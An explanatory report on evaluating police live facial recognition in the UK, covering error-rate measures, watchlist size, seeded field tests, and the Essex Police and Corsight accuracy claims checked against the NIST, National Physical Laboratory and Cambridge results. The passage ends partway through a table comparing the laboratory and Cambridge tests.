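# What independent field trials of police facial recognition reveal about evaluating deployed AI

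## How police facial recognition works and how it is tested

Police facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored photographs of known people and reports likely matches. Police in the UK and the US use it to identify people in crime footage. Some British forces also use it live, scanning people as they walk down a street to find those wanted by the courts or police. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began public trials of live use in 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. Outside researchers have since tested several of these systems on passers-by, so the technology has an unusually long record of field testing for an AI product.

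Police use of live facial recognition is spreading quickly. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales as users in March 2026. That is the latest official count, but it is already too low. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) reported the first use by Cambridgeshire Police in September, and Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment from South Wales Police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans available to forces. The UK's data protection regulator warned in August that a growing number of forces were adopting live recognition with no prior experience of it in public places, according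 to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

### A live deployment, step by step

Live facial recognition (LFR) compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time and alerts officers to possible matches. The watchlist is a set of photographs of people officers hope to find, and police build a new one for each deployment. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a watchlist may include suspects, wanted people, missing or vulnerable people, and those who pose a risk to themselves or others.

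Poor photographs weaken every later step. OSAC, a US body that writes guidance for forensic science, gives the fullest public account of the engineering in its *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024). It says to use photographs that meet the standard for mugshots or passports, and to consider enrolling more than one per person.

During a deployment, the camera sits on a van or a lamppost, and signs warn people that they are about to walk past it. The software can only work with faces in the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where faces are large, sharp and frontal enough. This zone can be narrow. Software typically needs 64 to 128 pixels between a person's eyes, and adult eyes are about 64 millimetres apart. At 80 pixels between the eyes, each millimetre of the scene takes up 1.25 pixels, so a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide covers about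 a metre and a half of pavement. Testers count recognition opportunities, each of which is one person passing once through the area the camera covers.

The software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. It compares that template with the template of every watchlist photograph and gives each pair a similarity score. This takes a lot of computing. OSAC suggests processing 15 to 20 video frames a second for a fast-moving crowd, and warns that an overloaded system may skip frames to catch up and miss alerts. A laboratory test would not reveal this fault if it ran the matching software on stored video, without having to keep up with a live feed.

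The system raises an alert if the best score exceeds the face-match threshold, and otherwise deletes the face data at once. The police set the threshold, but its scale differs between products, so a threshold can't be interpreted without the product's name. POST cites a threshold of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in some police systems. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a rival product by the UK's national measurement institute, uses 55 as its main setting.

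Products also differ in which video frame they log, and an evaluator needs to find this out early. Some systems alert on the first frame that clears the threshold, while others keep tracking the person and use a better frame if one appears. A first-frame score may be lower than the best score the same face would have reached a moment later, so, as OSAC points out, evaluators can't use those logs to work out what a higher threshold would have done.

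The alert shows an operator the live face beside the watchlist photograph, ideally with the full video frame so that officers can spot the person in the crowd. The operator then decides whether the alert looks credible enough to act on, a step called adjudication. Rejecting the match is called an override. If the operator accepts it, the alert goes to an officer on the street, who makes the final decision on whether to approach, according to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the national guidance for forces in England and Wales. The operator and the officer have to make these decisions before the person has walked too far away.

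The officer then stops the person and tries to establish who they are. The stop may end in an arrest, a check on someone under court-imposed conditions, or an apology. OSAC recommends a separate category, "unconfirmed", for alerts that the operator believed but nobody could confirm. If an operator wrongly overrides a correct match, it is recorded as a false alert and the wanted person leaves without being stopped.

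The human steps vary between police forces. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that practice differed between forces in the recent live deployments he had observed. Two forces with identical software could therefore get different results, so a trial at one is weak evidence about the other.

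### Searches of stored images and searches by phone

A retrospective search compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still or a doorbell clip, with a database of photographs. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. A trained operator looks through the list for a match, and an investigating officer weighs any match against the other evidence. The main database for UK forces is the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Every force in England and Wales uses retrospective search, and police run over 25,000 face searches a month on the national database, according to the Home Office factsheet. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only this form of facial recognition.

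Tests of retrospective search differ from tests of live recognition because there is no passing crowd to scan. They measure how often the right person appears in the list of results when that person's photograph is in the database, and how often the software returns someone else when it isn't.

In officer-initiated use (police documents call it "operator-initiated"), an officer who is already dealing with someone photographs them with a phone app, which checks the picture against a list of known people. This is meant to identify people who cannot or will not give their name. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it, and the Met is trialling it. Because officers choose whom to photograph, a good evaluation would record those choices as well as how accurately the software matches faces.

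### What the testers count

Suppose 10,000 people each walk past a live camera once, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, is 0.2%. The invented counts below show the same crowd at two threshold settings.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
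| People not on the watchlist who trigger an alert | 10 of 9,980 | 2 of 9,980 |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | 90% | 80% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Precision | 18 of 28 alerts (64%) | 16 of 18 alerts (89%) |

TPIR is the share of recognition opportunities involving people on the watchlist in which the system correctly identifies them. FPIR is the share of recognition opportunities involving people not on the watchlist that produce an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

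Raising the threshold removed eight false alerts, but the system missed two more wanted people. A higher threshold doesn't change the scores, so it can only remove alerts, and some of those it removes will usually be correct. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves the police to balance these two kinds of error, and they must take account of their duty to treat everyone equally. A TPIR means little without the FPIR measured at the same threshold, because a supplier can bring either figure close to perfect by letting the other get worse.

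Much of the public argument about these systems comes from dividing the same number of false alerts by different totals. At the lower threshold in the table, the ten false alerts are 0.1% of the people scanned who were not on the watchlist, and 36% of all alerts. Both figures are correct, and a headline could call either one "the error rate". Police guidance uses the first kind of figure, including the College of Policing's limit of about one false alert per 1,000 faces. Officers responding to alerts encounter the second kind, which is the share of alerts that are false.

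Precision also depends on how many passers-by are on the watchlist. If only 2 of the 10,000 are on it, and the lower threshold and its two rates stay the same, the system still produces about ten false alerts but finds at most two wanted people, so at least five in six alerts are wrong. OSAC likewise notes that where few wanted people are present, even a high-performing system may produce more false alerts than correct ones.

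FPIR has a dependency of its own, on the size of the watchlist. The system compares each passer-by with every photograph, so each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory uses a simple scaling rule for this. For a watchlist of *N* photographs and a threshold *T*, and as long as the rate is small,

FPIR(*c* × *N*, *T*) ≈ *c* × FPIR(*N*, *T*).

A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, while TPIR stays roughly the same. Under the scaling rule, doubling either the watchlist size or the number of people scanned doubles the false alerts, although the College of Policing's guidance treats watchlist size as the lesser influence. A published FPIR is therefore hard to interpret without the watchlist size and threshold used to measure it.

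### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how much of the real deployment they include.

A *technology evaluation* runs the software on recorded data. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's Apollo 4 software is one, although its recordings came from real streets. In July and August 2022, 401 recruited people, most of them from acting and extras agencies, walked repeatedly past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff. The Met had the footage collected to test a different product, NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC.

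For the 2026 test, the laboratory ran Corsight's software over the same footage against two watchlists. The first mixed the recruits' photographs with about 180,000 custody photographs, so every failure to recognise a recruit was a miss. The second held only the custody photographs, so every alert on a recruit was false. The laboratory set the software to log every match scoring 35 or more, far below normal settings, which let it later calculate the rates of misses and false alerts at any higher threshold.

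Recorded data lets evaluators compare products on identical faces and repeat the test after a software update. It leaves out the operators, the officers and the strain on live equipment, and it covers only the weather during filming, which was bright and sunny on all five days.

A *scenario evaluation* tests the complete system in a staged setting that imitates the intended use, such as volunteers walking through a mock station entrance. The testers know who everyone is and can vary the lighting or crowd density. But false alerts from a good system are so rare that measuring FPIR takes thousands or tens of thousands of recognition opportunities, which OSAC considers almost impracticable, and very expensive, to get with volunteers alone.

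An *operational evaluation* measures the system in real use, with the force's watchlist and staff and real passers-by. Enough people pass to measure false alerts, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, so operational records alone cannot yield a TPIR.

Testers usually count misses with a seeded test, in which recruited people whose photographs are on a watchlist walk past the cameras. They often run it during a live deployment, so that the recruits are mixed into a real crowd. The size of that crowd is also hard to measure, because the system's own tally leaves out anyone it failed to detect and can count a person twice if they briefly leave view. OSAC lists manual counts, sampled time periods and independent people-counting software as alternatives, each with its own errors.

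OSAC treats the supplier's recommended threshold as a starting point only, and advises a scenario or operational evaluation before a force relies on it.

### The main trials and tests

The early British trials all used NeoFace. The Met tested it with the National Physical Laboratory, Cardiff University evaluated its use in South Wales, and Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the London deployments separately. The two US entries are laboratory tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The last column lists who paid for or commissioned the work or, failing that, which police force hosted it, because a tester's independence depends partly on that relationship.

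| Date | Place | Software | Who tested | Funder, commissioner or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Mainly London | NEC NeoFace | The Met with the National Physical Laboratory | The Met |
| 2017–2018 | South Wales | NEC NeoFace | Cardiff University | South Wales Police |
| 2017 (published) | US, recorded video | Several suppliers | NIST | US government |
| 2018–2019 | London | NEC NeoFace | University of Essex | UK Economic and Social Research Council |
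| 2019 (published) | US, stored photographs | Many suppliers | NIST | US government |
| 2022 (published 2023) | London and Cardiff | NEC NeoFace | National Physical Laboratory | The Met |
| 2025 | UK, stored photographs | Police National Database face search | National Physical Laboratory | Home Office |
| October 2025 – March 2026 | Croydon, south London, fixed cameras | The Met's live system | The Met | The Met |
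| 2026 | UK, on the 2022 street footage | Corsight Apollo 4 | National Physical Laboratory | National Biometric Function with the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser |

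## Checking a supplier's accuracy claim

A police force usually has an accuracy figure from the supplier before it tests the software itself. These questions, asked in order, help it judge how much to rely on that figure.

1. Which version of the software does it describe? Algorithms improve quickly. Patrick Grother of NIST, in *Face Recognition* (2026), shows two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, and two from 2014 failed to.
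2. Which task did the software perform? One-to-one verification checks a face against a single photograph, as a passport gate does. A watchlist requires one-to-many search.
3. Which images did the testers use? Mugshots are much easier to match than faces in a crowd.
4. Which threshold did they set, and will the force use the same one?
5. How many photographs were in the database?
6. Who ran the test, and who paid for it?
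7. Has the tester published the result, so that an outsider can look it up?

If the answer to either of the first two questions shows that the supplier's figure describes a different product or a different task, the check can end there.

### Essex Police and the figure of 0.0006

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024. Its software comes from the Israeli company Corsight, through the contractor Digital Barriers. The public sector equality duty legally requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, and police forces usually record their reasoning in an equality impact assessment. The privacy group Big Brother Watch obtained the Essex assessment under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* checked the assessment's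 claims in 2025.

Essex Police wrote that Corsight's algorithm had "a bias differential FMR of 0.0006 overall", the lowest of any NIST had tested, and cited its supplier as the source. FMR is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as a match. Computer Weekly found neither the 0.0006 figure nor any support for the ranking in NIST's published results.

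The force's revised assessment, Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, explains where the number came from. NIST tested a version called Corsight_003 in 2022, and the assessment gives its false match rates for four groups:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0010 |
| Black men | 0.0007 |
| White women | 0.0005 |
| Black women | 0.0011 |

The "bias differential" is the highest rate minus the lowest, 0.0011 − 0.0005 = 0.0006. This is a poor measure of bias. On the same figures, the software was 2.2 times as likely to confuse two Black women as two white women. The difference shrinks whenever the threshold goes up. If a stricter setting cut every rate to a tenth, the differential would fall to 0.00006 and the software would look ten times fairer, but the rate for Black women would still be 2.2 times the rate for white women. The testers chose the threshold to produce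 the rate for white men, so that rate isn't a finding. NIST calls its own choice of white men as the reference group arbitrary in a 2019 annex on its one-to-many tests.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page uses ratios instead. It divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, then divides the highest group's false match rate by the lowest. Corsight's ratio was 113, and at least 21 algorithms had a lower one, according to Computer Weekly. The best, from the French company IDEMIA, had a ratio of 5. The highest and lowest rates among 50 groups will usually be further apart than those among four. A ranking from 2025 also can't disprove a claim about how Corsight ranked in 2022, but it does contradict the force's statement that the figure was the lowest "at the time of writing".

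The figure also came from the wrong task. NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that the measure Corsight cited was for one-to-one verification.

Essex Police wrote that it would set its Corsight system "at 0.6 or above", the level at which false positives were equally common across demographic groups. But the National Physical Laboratory found this for another company's product, NEC's NeoFace, which the Met and South Wales Police use. A NeoFace score of 0.6 has no known equivalent on Corsight's scale. The force also doesn't appear to have followed its own assessment on the threshold, since Jennings gives the setting for every deployment as 55 on a scale of 1 to 100.

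Essex Police also had evidence from a test that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in September 2022. The department tested algorithms in busy conditions with cameras of varying quality, and gave each company an alias (Corsight was "Tioga"). According to Jennings, Corsight's software correctly identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch objected that the test covered only correct identifications and did not compare false positives between groups. That is a serious gap, because false positives can get the wrong person stopped. NIST had reported in 2019 that differences between groups were much larger for false positives than for misses, so a good result on correct identifications can't rule out bias.

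Corsight later advertised itself as "#1" in overall recognition and for dark-skinned, Asian and female faces. The department responded in August 2023 that it did not know what "#1" referred to, and that its rules required companies to clear such claims with it first.

### What the company and the force replied

Corsight told Computer Weekly that the facts in the article were "partial, manipulated and misleading", and that tests by NIST and others had proven its algorithms to be the least biased in the industry. It did not say which facts were wrong or where the 0.0006 figure came from.

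Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. It also said that it had scanned 1.7 million faces in more than 50 deployments, with over 200 positive alerts and one false positive, which it blamed on a low-quality watchlist photograph. The University of Cambridge was already testing the software with the force, and the National Physical Laboratory had agreed to test it. The supplier was also certified under ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI and does not cover error rates. The force did not explain why it had relied on tests of a different algorithm.

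The deployment record is evidence that false alerts were rare, but a single false alert can't show whether they fall evenly across groups. In February 2025, Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* put the system's accuracy at 99.9997%, based on one false alert in 383,356 scans. This calculation counts every scan without an alert as a success, even if the system missed a wanted person, so a system that never raised an alert would score 100%.

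The force told Big Brother Watch that, as of 16 January 2025, it had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. Jennings does, however, describe a two-day acceptance test in July 2024 involving police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The force recorded no false positives at a threshold of 0.45 (45 on the 100-point scale) and concluded that this setting was safe. This is weak evidence, because the National Physical Laboratory's later results imply only about one false alert per 8,300 passages at that threshold, with a watchlist of 1,800. A group of officers walking past a camera for two days would probably have triggered none, however unequally the software treated demographic groups.

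### From one comparison to a whole watchlist

The one-to-one figure covers only one of the many comparisons in a watchlist search. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches a passer-by with one photograph of somebody else. The chance that it avoids this mistake is 1 − *f*. If it makes *N* independent comparisons, the chance that it avoids the mistake every time is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

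FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

When *N* × *f* is much smaller than 1, the result is very close to *N* × *f*. The National Physical Laboratory's scaling rule is based on this approximation.

| False match rate *f* | 100 photographs | 2,000 photographs | 18,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.018% |

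The 0.0006 differential comes from the setting in the top row. Essex's watchlists hold about 2,000 photographs on average. At the rates in the force's own assessment, a list of that length would produce a false alert for 89% of Black women and 63% of white women who walked past. The differential of 0.06 percentage points would become a gap of 26 points. No force would run a system like that. Essex uses a far stricter threshold on its vans, so rates from the lax setting are little evidence of how its live system performs.

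Grother gives a more realistic example. A casino uses software with a false match rate of one in a million to compare each visitor with a list of 500 known cheats. Each visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino should expect about five false matches.

Those calculations use one value of *f* for every comparison, but in practice *f* varies with who is walking past and whose photographs are on the watchlist. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 photographs of one group of people and 80,000 of another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger. For simplicity, the example assumes no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches from each group then produce 200 false positives for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. An evaluator therefore needs to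 know the make-up of the watchlist, as well as the supplier's error rates, to predict who will be falsely flagged.

The formula does not apply to every product. Grother told Computer Weekly that some products do not carry out a one-to-many search as *N* separate comparisons, and he notes in his slides that for some algorithms the FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows. For such products, NIST advises measuring demographic effects in separate one-to-many tests. Computer Weekly asked Corsight whether it had done further testing by running *N* one-to-one comparisons, but Corsight did not answer. An evaluator can check how a product behaves by running the same footage against a short watchlist and a long one.

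### What the NIST benchmark measures

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation is the benchmark suppliers cite most often in the claims discussed here. Companies from any country can submit algorithms for free, and NIST runs them on images it keeps secret. It publishes separate results for one-to-one verification and one-to-many search. Grother states in his slides that the benchmark is not a certification.

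In the one-to-many test, NIST scores an algorithm by how often it misses a person who is in the database. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

The best results show very low error rates. In early 2025 NEC led the test on a database of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. It came first in every mugshot scenario, including the one with 12 million identities, and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top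 placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

The one-to-one track has different leaders. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported more than 350 submissions in March 2026 and listed QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. A supplier that claims to be "top-ranked by NIST" should be able to name the track, image type and date.

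To demonstrate the state of the art, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people, then searched it with ten algorithms using other photographs of himself. The algorithms returned him as the top match, with a high score, for photographs that included one in shadow and one in full profile. For a few photographs, most or all of the algorithms failed to find him. For one of these, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th.

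In his summary, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the picture falls within what he calls the capture envelope, which covers factors such as head angle, lighting, blur, resolution and anything hiding the face. His example of a well-posed picture allows the head to turn only 5 degrees to either side. People walking down a street, looking at their phones or at each other, often fall outside the envelope.

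Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very low-resolution images of faces can produce high similarity scores between different people. NIST's demographic tables don't cover this problem because they are based on comparisons between high-quality frontal portraits.

A mugshot ranking therefore can't replace a street test. The benchmark's database of 12 million is about 6,000 times as large as an Essex watchlist, which makes it much harder than street use, but its image quality makes it much easier. NIST also runs a test on video of people who are not posing for the camera, and buyers should ask a supplier of live recognition for its results on that test.

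Accuracy can also differ between versions of an algorithm. NIST's entry for Corsight was already about three years old when Computer Weekly examined it, and most developers submit a new algorithm every year or two. ID Tech's *Corsight sets bias benchmark in new NIST evaluation* reported a still stronger claim by the company, that its false match rate was exactly the same for Black and white people, among both men and women. The rates in Essex's assessment don't show that for Corsight_003, so the claim was either about another version or wrong.

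### Reading a press release against the test report

These checks are still needed when a supplier cites a good independent test. On 23 March 2026, Corsight AI (2026) reported that its software had achieved a TPIR of over 89% and a false positive rate of 0.17% in the National Physical Laboratory's test, "significantly exceeding current policing guidelines".

Taken at face value, 0.17% exceeds the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. But that figure comes without the size of the watchlist, which the National Physical Laboratory's report gives. All figures below are for a threshold of 55.

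| Photographs on watchlist | False positive rate | Roughly | How obtained | Below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 0.17% | 1 in 570 | Measured | No |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 in 5,700 | Calculated | Yes |
| 1,800 | 0.002% | 1 in 57,000 | Calculated | Yes |

The company was right that its product met the guideline at realistic watchlist sizes, but it quoted the only figure that doesn't show this. The release mentioned watchlists of "up to 180,000 images" in the paragraph before the error rate, but didn't connect the two.

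The laboratory ran the software only against the full set of 180,000 photographs. It calculated the lower two rates by dividing that result by 10 and by 100, which assumes that the false positive rate is proportional to the number of photographs. If Corsight's product is one of the exceptions Grother describes, its rate with 18,000 photographs would be higher than 0.017%. The revised Essex assessment repeats the 0.017% figure but doesn't label it a projection.

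Running the same formula backwards shows how far the 2022 evidence was from real use. A rate of 0.17% over 180,000 photographs implies about one false match per 100 million comparisons, the bottom row of the earlier table. The four rates behind the 0.0006 came from a setting that allowed about 100,000 times as many false matches per comparison.

Other claims in the release also need checking. Corsight AI said its system "achieved the highest identification performance", but the laboratory tested no other product in that evaluation. Corsight also said that higher thresholds could eliminate false positives. The laboratory saw none above a score of 61, but a test of about 4,000 passages by 401 people can't establish that the true rate is zero. At a threshold of 63, the TPIR fell to 83%. Corsight called the product "Fortify", while the laboratory called the one it tested "Apollo 4", so a buyer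 should ask for written confirmation that the version on offer is the one the laboratory tested.

### What the law requires of the force

In Bridges, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal considered how far a British police force may rely on its supplier. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court ruled that use unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the technology, the data protection assessment was inadequate, and the force had not met its equality duty.

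The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that it did not relieve South Wales Police of its equality duty, which the force could not delegate. The force had never tried to confirm, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. It called the duty one "of process and not outcome", as Computer Weekly reports, and said that it requires an authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't yet know. A force can therefore breach the duty even if its software later turns out to be fair.

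A police force can commission a test for bias even if the supplier keeps its training data secret. NIST does this kind of testing by feeding images to an algorithm and measuring its errors, without seeing how the software works or what its makers trained it on.

Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, told Computer Weekly that the Essex assessment was "clearly inadequate" and did not meet the duty. This is her opinion, not a court ruling. Jennings argues in the force's defence that the country had no agreed standard for live facial recognition and, until very recently, no nationally approved testing. Forces therefore had to make reasonable efforts to get details of independent tests from their suppliers. On the reasoning in Bridges, a force does not discharge its own duty by signing a contract that makes the supplier responsible for testing. Essex Police later obtained independent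 evidence about the product it was using from Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. Both studies came out in March 2026, 19 months after regular deployments began.

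## Measuring how many wanted people the system finds in the street

A police force can't calculate the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from its deployment records, because they don't include the wanted people the system missed.

### Why deployment records cannot show misses

The number of correct alerts is the product of two unknowns:

correct alerts = passages by people on the watchlist × TPIR.

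The police see only the number of correct alerts. Ten correct alerts could mean a TPIR of about 90% if there were 11 passages, or 50% if there were 20.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police spent £320,000 on a trial in London and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. We can't tell from these totals whether hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did. The police should move the cameras in the first case, but doing so wouldn't help in the second.

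Essex Police publishes more detail than that, including the number of alerts, stops, arrests and faces scanned, and the length of the watchlist. In one deployment, its system raised 16 alerts among 11,776 faces. In another, it raised 3 among 22,101, with a watchlist of almost the same length. The alert rate differed tenfold, but we can't tell from these figures whether fewer wanted people walked past or the system missed a larger share of them.

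The uncertainty is also large in absolute terms. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* reports 173 alerts in the 22 deployments after Essex Police resumed live use in 2026. Independent tests of Corsight software at the threshold Essex uses found TPIRs of 89% and 50.7%. The system missed about 21 passages by people on the watchlist if the first figure applied to these deployments, and about 168 if the second did.

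Police can find some misses without recruiting anyone, by running saved footage again at a lower threshold. Essex Police did this after a deployment in Southend on 19 October 2024. According to Jennings, the van had scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 and raised five alerts, one of them false. When staff replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 instead of 55, the system flagged the original five people and four more. The four looked like the people in the watchlist photographs, but staff could not be certain of the matches. If all four new alerts were correct, the van had originally found four of at least eight listed people who passed it.

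This figure is a minimum, because a replay can't identify anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the camera never captured. Replays still take few resources, and any force could run them regularly if it planned ahead to keep the data. Essex normally deletes its watchlists within 24 hours of a deployment and its footage within 31 days.

### How to run a seeded test

The National Physical Laboratory describes the seeded test behind the 2022 street footage in enough detail for others to copy.

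1. **Recruit.** The 401 recruits were aged 12 to 76. The under-18s were volunteers from the Police Cadets. Everyone gave informed consent, and the Met kept the list linking names to reference numbers. The laboratory warned that a smaller group would have made real differences between demographic groups harder to detect.
2. **Photograph.** Staff took a custody-style picture of each person, facing the camera squarely in even light against a plain grey background. They took another if the first did not meet the police standard.
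3. **Enrol.** The evaluators added these pictures to a watchlist. They used pictures taken on the same day as the walks, without glasses or face masks.
4. **Brief.** Organisers told recruits to walk normally through the zone of recognition. They did not need to look at the camera, but they were not to look down at a phone while approaching it. They could walk in pairs and talk, and could wear hats and sunglasses.
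5. **Log each walk.** Each recruit wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned for each of ten walks. The route took at least a minute to complete, which kept one walk separate from the next.
6. **Count.** The evaluators compared the software's matches with the log. They merged duplicates when two cameras caught the same walk, and accounted for walks in which the software had logged no face at all.

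Several of these choices affect the measured TPIR. Using a same-day photograph removes the effects of ageing, weight change and new beards, which occur with a real watchlist. The rule about phones removes one of the most common causes of a poor view of the face. Allowing sunglasses makes the test harder. Anyone who quotes a TPIR from a seeded test should be able to say what the organisers decided on each point.

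The counting also needs care, because ten walks by one person are not ten independent tests. Someone whose photograph matches badly may be missed every time. The laboratory therefore calculated a separate TPIR for each recruit and averaged those. Its overall result was 89.3%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.9 percentage points. Had it treated all 3,988 walks as independent, the standard error would have been

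√(0.893 × 0.107 / 3,988) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

which is too small. The 3,988 walks carried about as much information as 1,200 walks by 1,200 different people. An evaluator with a fixed budget will usually learn more from extra recruits than from extra walks.

### The laboratory's result: 89%

The threshold affects the result less than one might expect. The table gives the TPIR the laboratory measured for Corsight's Apollo 4 at six thresholds, along with the false alerts at each. The last column scales the measured FPIR down to a watchlist of 1,800, close to the size of Essex's.

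| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, 180,000 photographs | Expected FPIR, 1,800 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | None observed | Below 1 in 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 finds between four and five more of every 100 listed people who pass, but multiplies false alerts by seven. The false alert rates are much less certain than the TPIRs. The 0.17% rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts, which three people caused.

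The day of the test affected the true positive identification rate (TPIR) about as much as the threshold did. At a threshold of 55, TPIR ranged from 84% to 93% across the five test dates, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

| Date in 2022 | Place | Estimated crowd per hour | Recruits | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 3,400 | 71 | 84.2% |
| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 4,400 | 60 | 91.0% |
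| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 4,800 | 89 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 4,000 | 136 | 93.3% |
| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 1,600 | 45 | 91.2% |

The cause of the variation is unclear. All five days were sunny. Oxford Street produced the two worst results but also a good one, so location can't be the whole explanation. TPIR also didn't fall steadily as the crowd grew. Different recruits came on different dates, which accounts for some of the variation. The laboratory notes, for example, that more Black recruits attended on 28 July, and Black men had the highest TPIR in the test.

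A force that tested on only one day would have reported 84% on 7 July or 93% on 28 July. The standard error for a single day was about two points, so the force would have had no reason to expect a nine-point difference on another day. A seeded test should run on several days, preferably in more than one season.

### The Cambridge result: 50.7%

In February 2025 University of Cambridge researchers tested the Corsight system that Essex Police was using. They had 188 actors walk past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Jennings says the study broadly replicated the laboratory's earlier work on NEC's software and was designed to reproduce the conditions of a real deployment. Essex Police published the report, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, in March 2026. It also covers who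 appears on watchlists and whether deployments affect crime.

The Corsight system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False identifications were extremely rare. The system was more likely to find men than women, and more likely to find Black participants than other participants.

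The study was smaller than the laboratory's, but not small enough for chance to explain a gap of nearly 39 percentage points. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, a news digest, quotes a total of 2,251 observations from the report, which is about 12 per actor. Suppose, very cautiously, that all the walks by one actor carry no more information than a single walk. The margin of error at 95% confidence is then

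1.96 × √(0.507 × 0.493 / 188) ≈ 7 percentage points.

If only half of the actors were on the watchlist, the margin of error rises to about 10 points. Even then, the upper end of the plausible range is about 61%, far below the lowest laboratory result.

### Why the two results differ

Nobody has published a full explanation. The table sets out the conditions that could matter.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge, as the force and the press describe it |
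|---|---|---|
| Software | Apollo 4 | Corsight software on the Essex vans, no version given |
| Reference photographs | Custody standard, same day | No description |
| Watchlist | Recruits plus about 180,000 others | No description, but Essex lists average 2,000 |
| Cameras | Two police cameras per site, with the software run later on the recordings | Working cameras on marked vans |
| Season and weather | July and August, bright sun | February |
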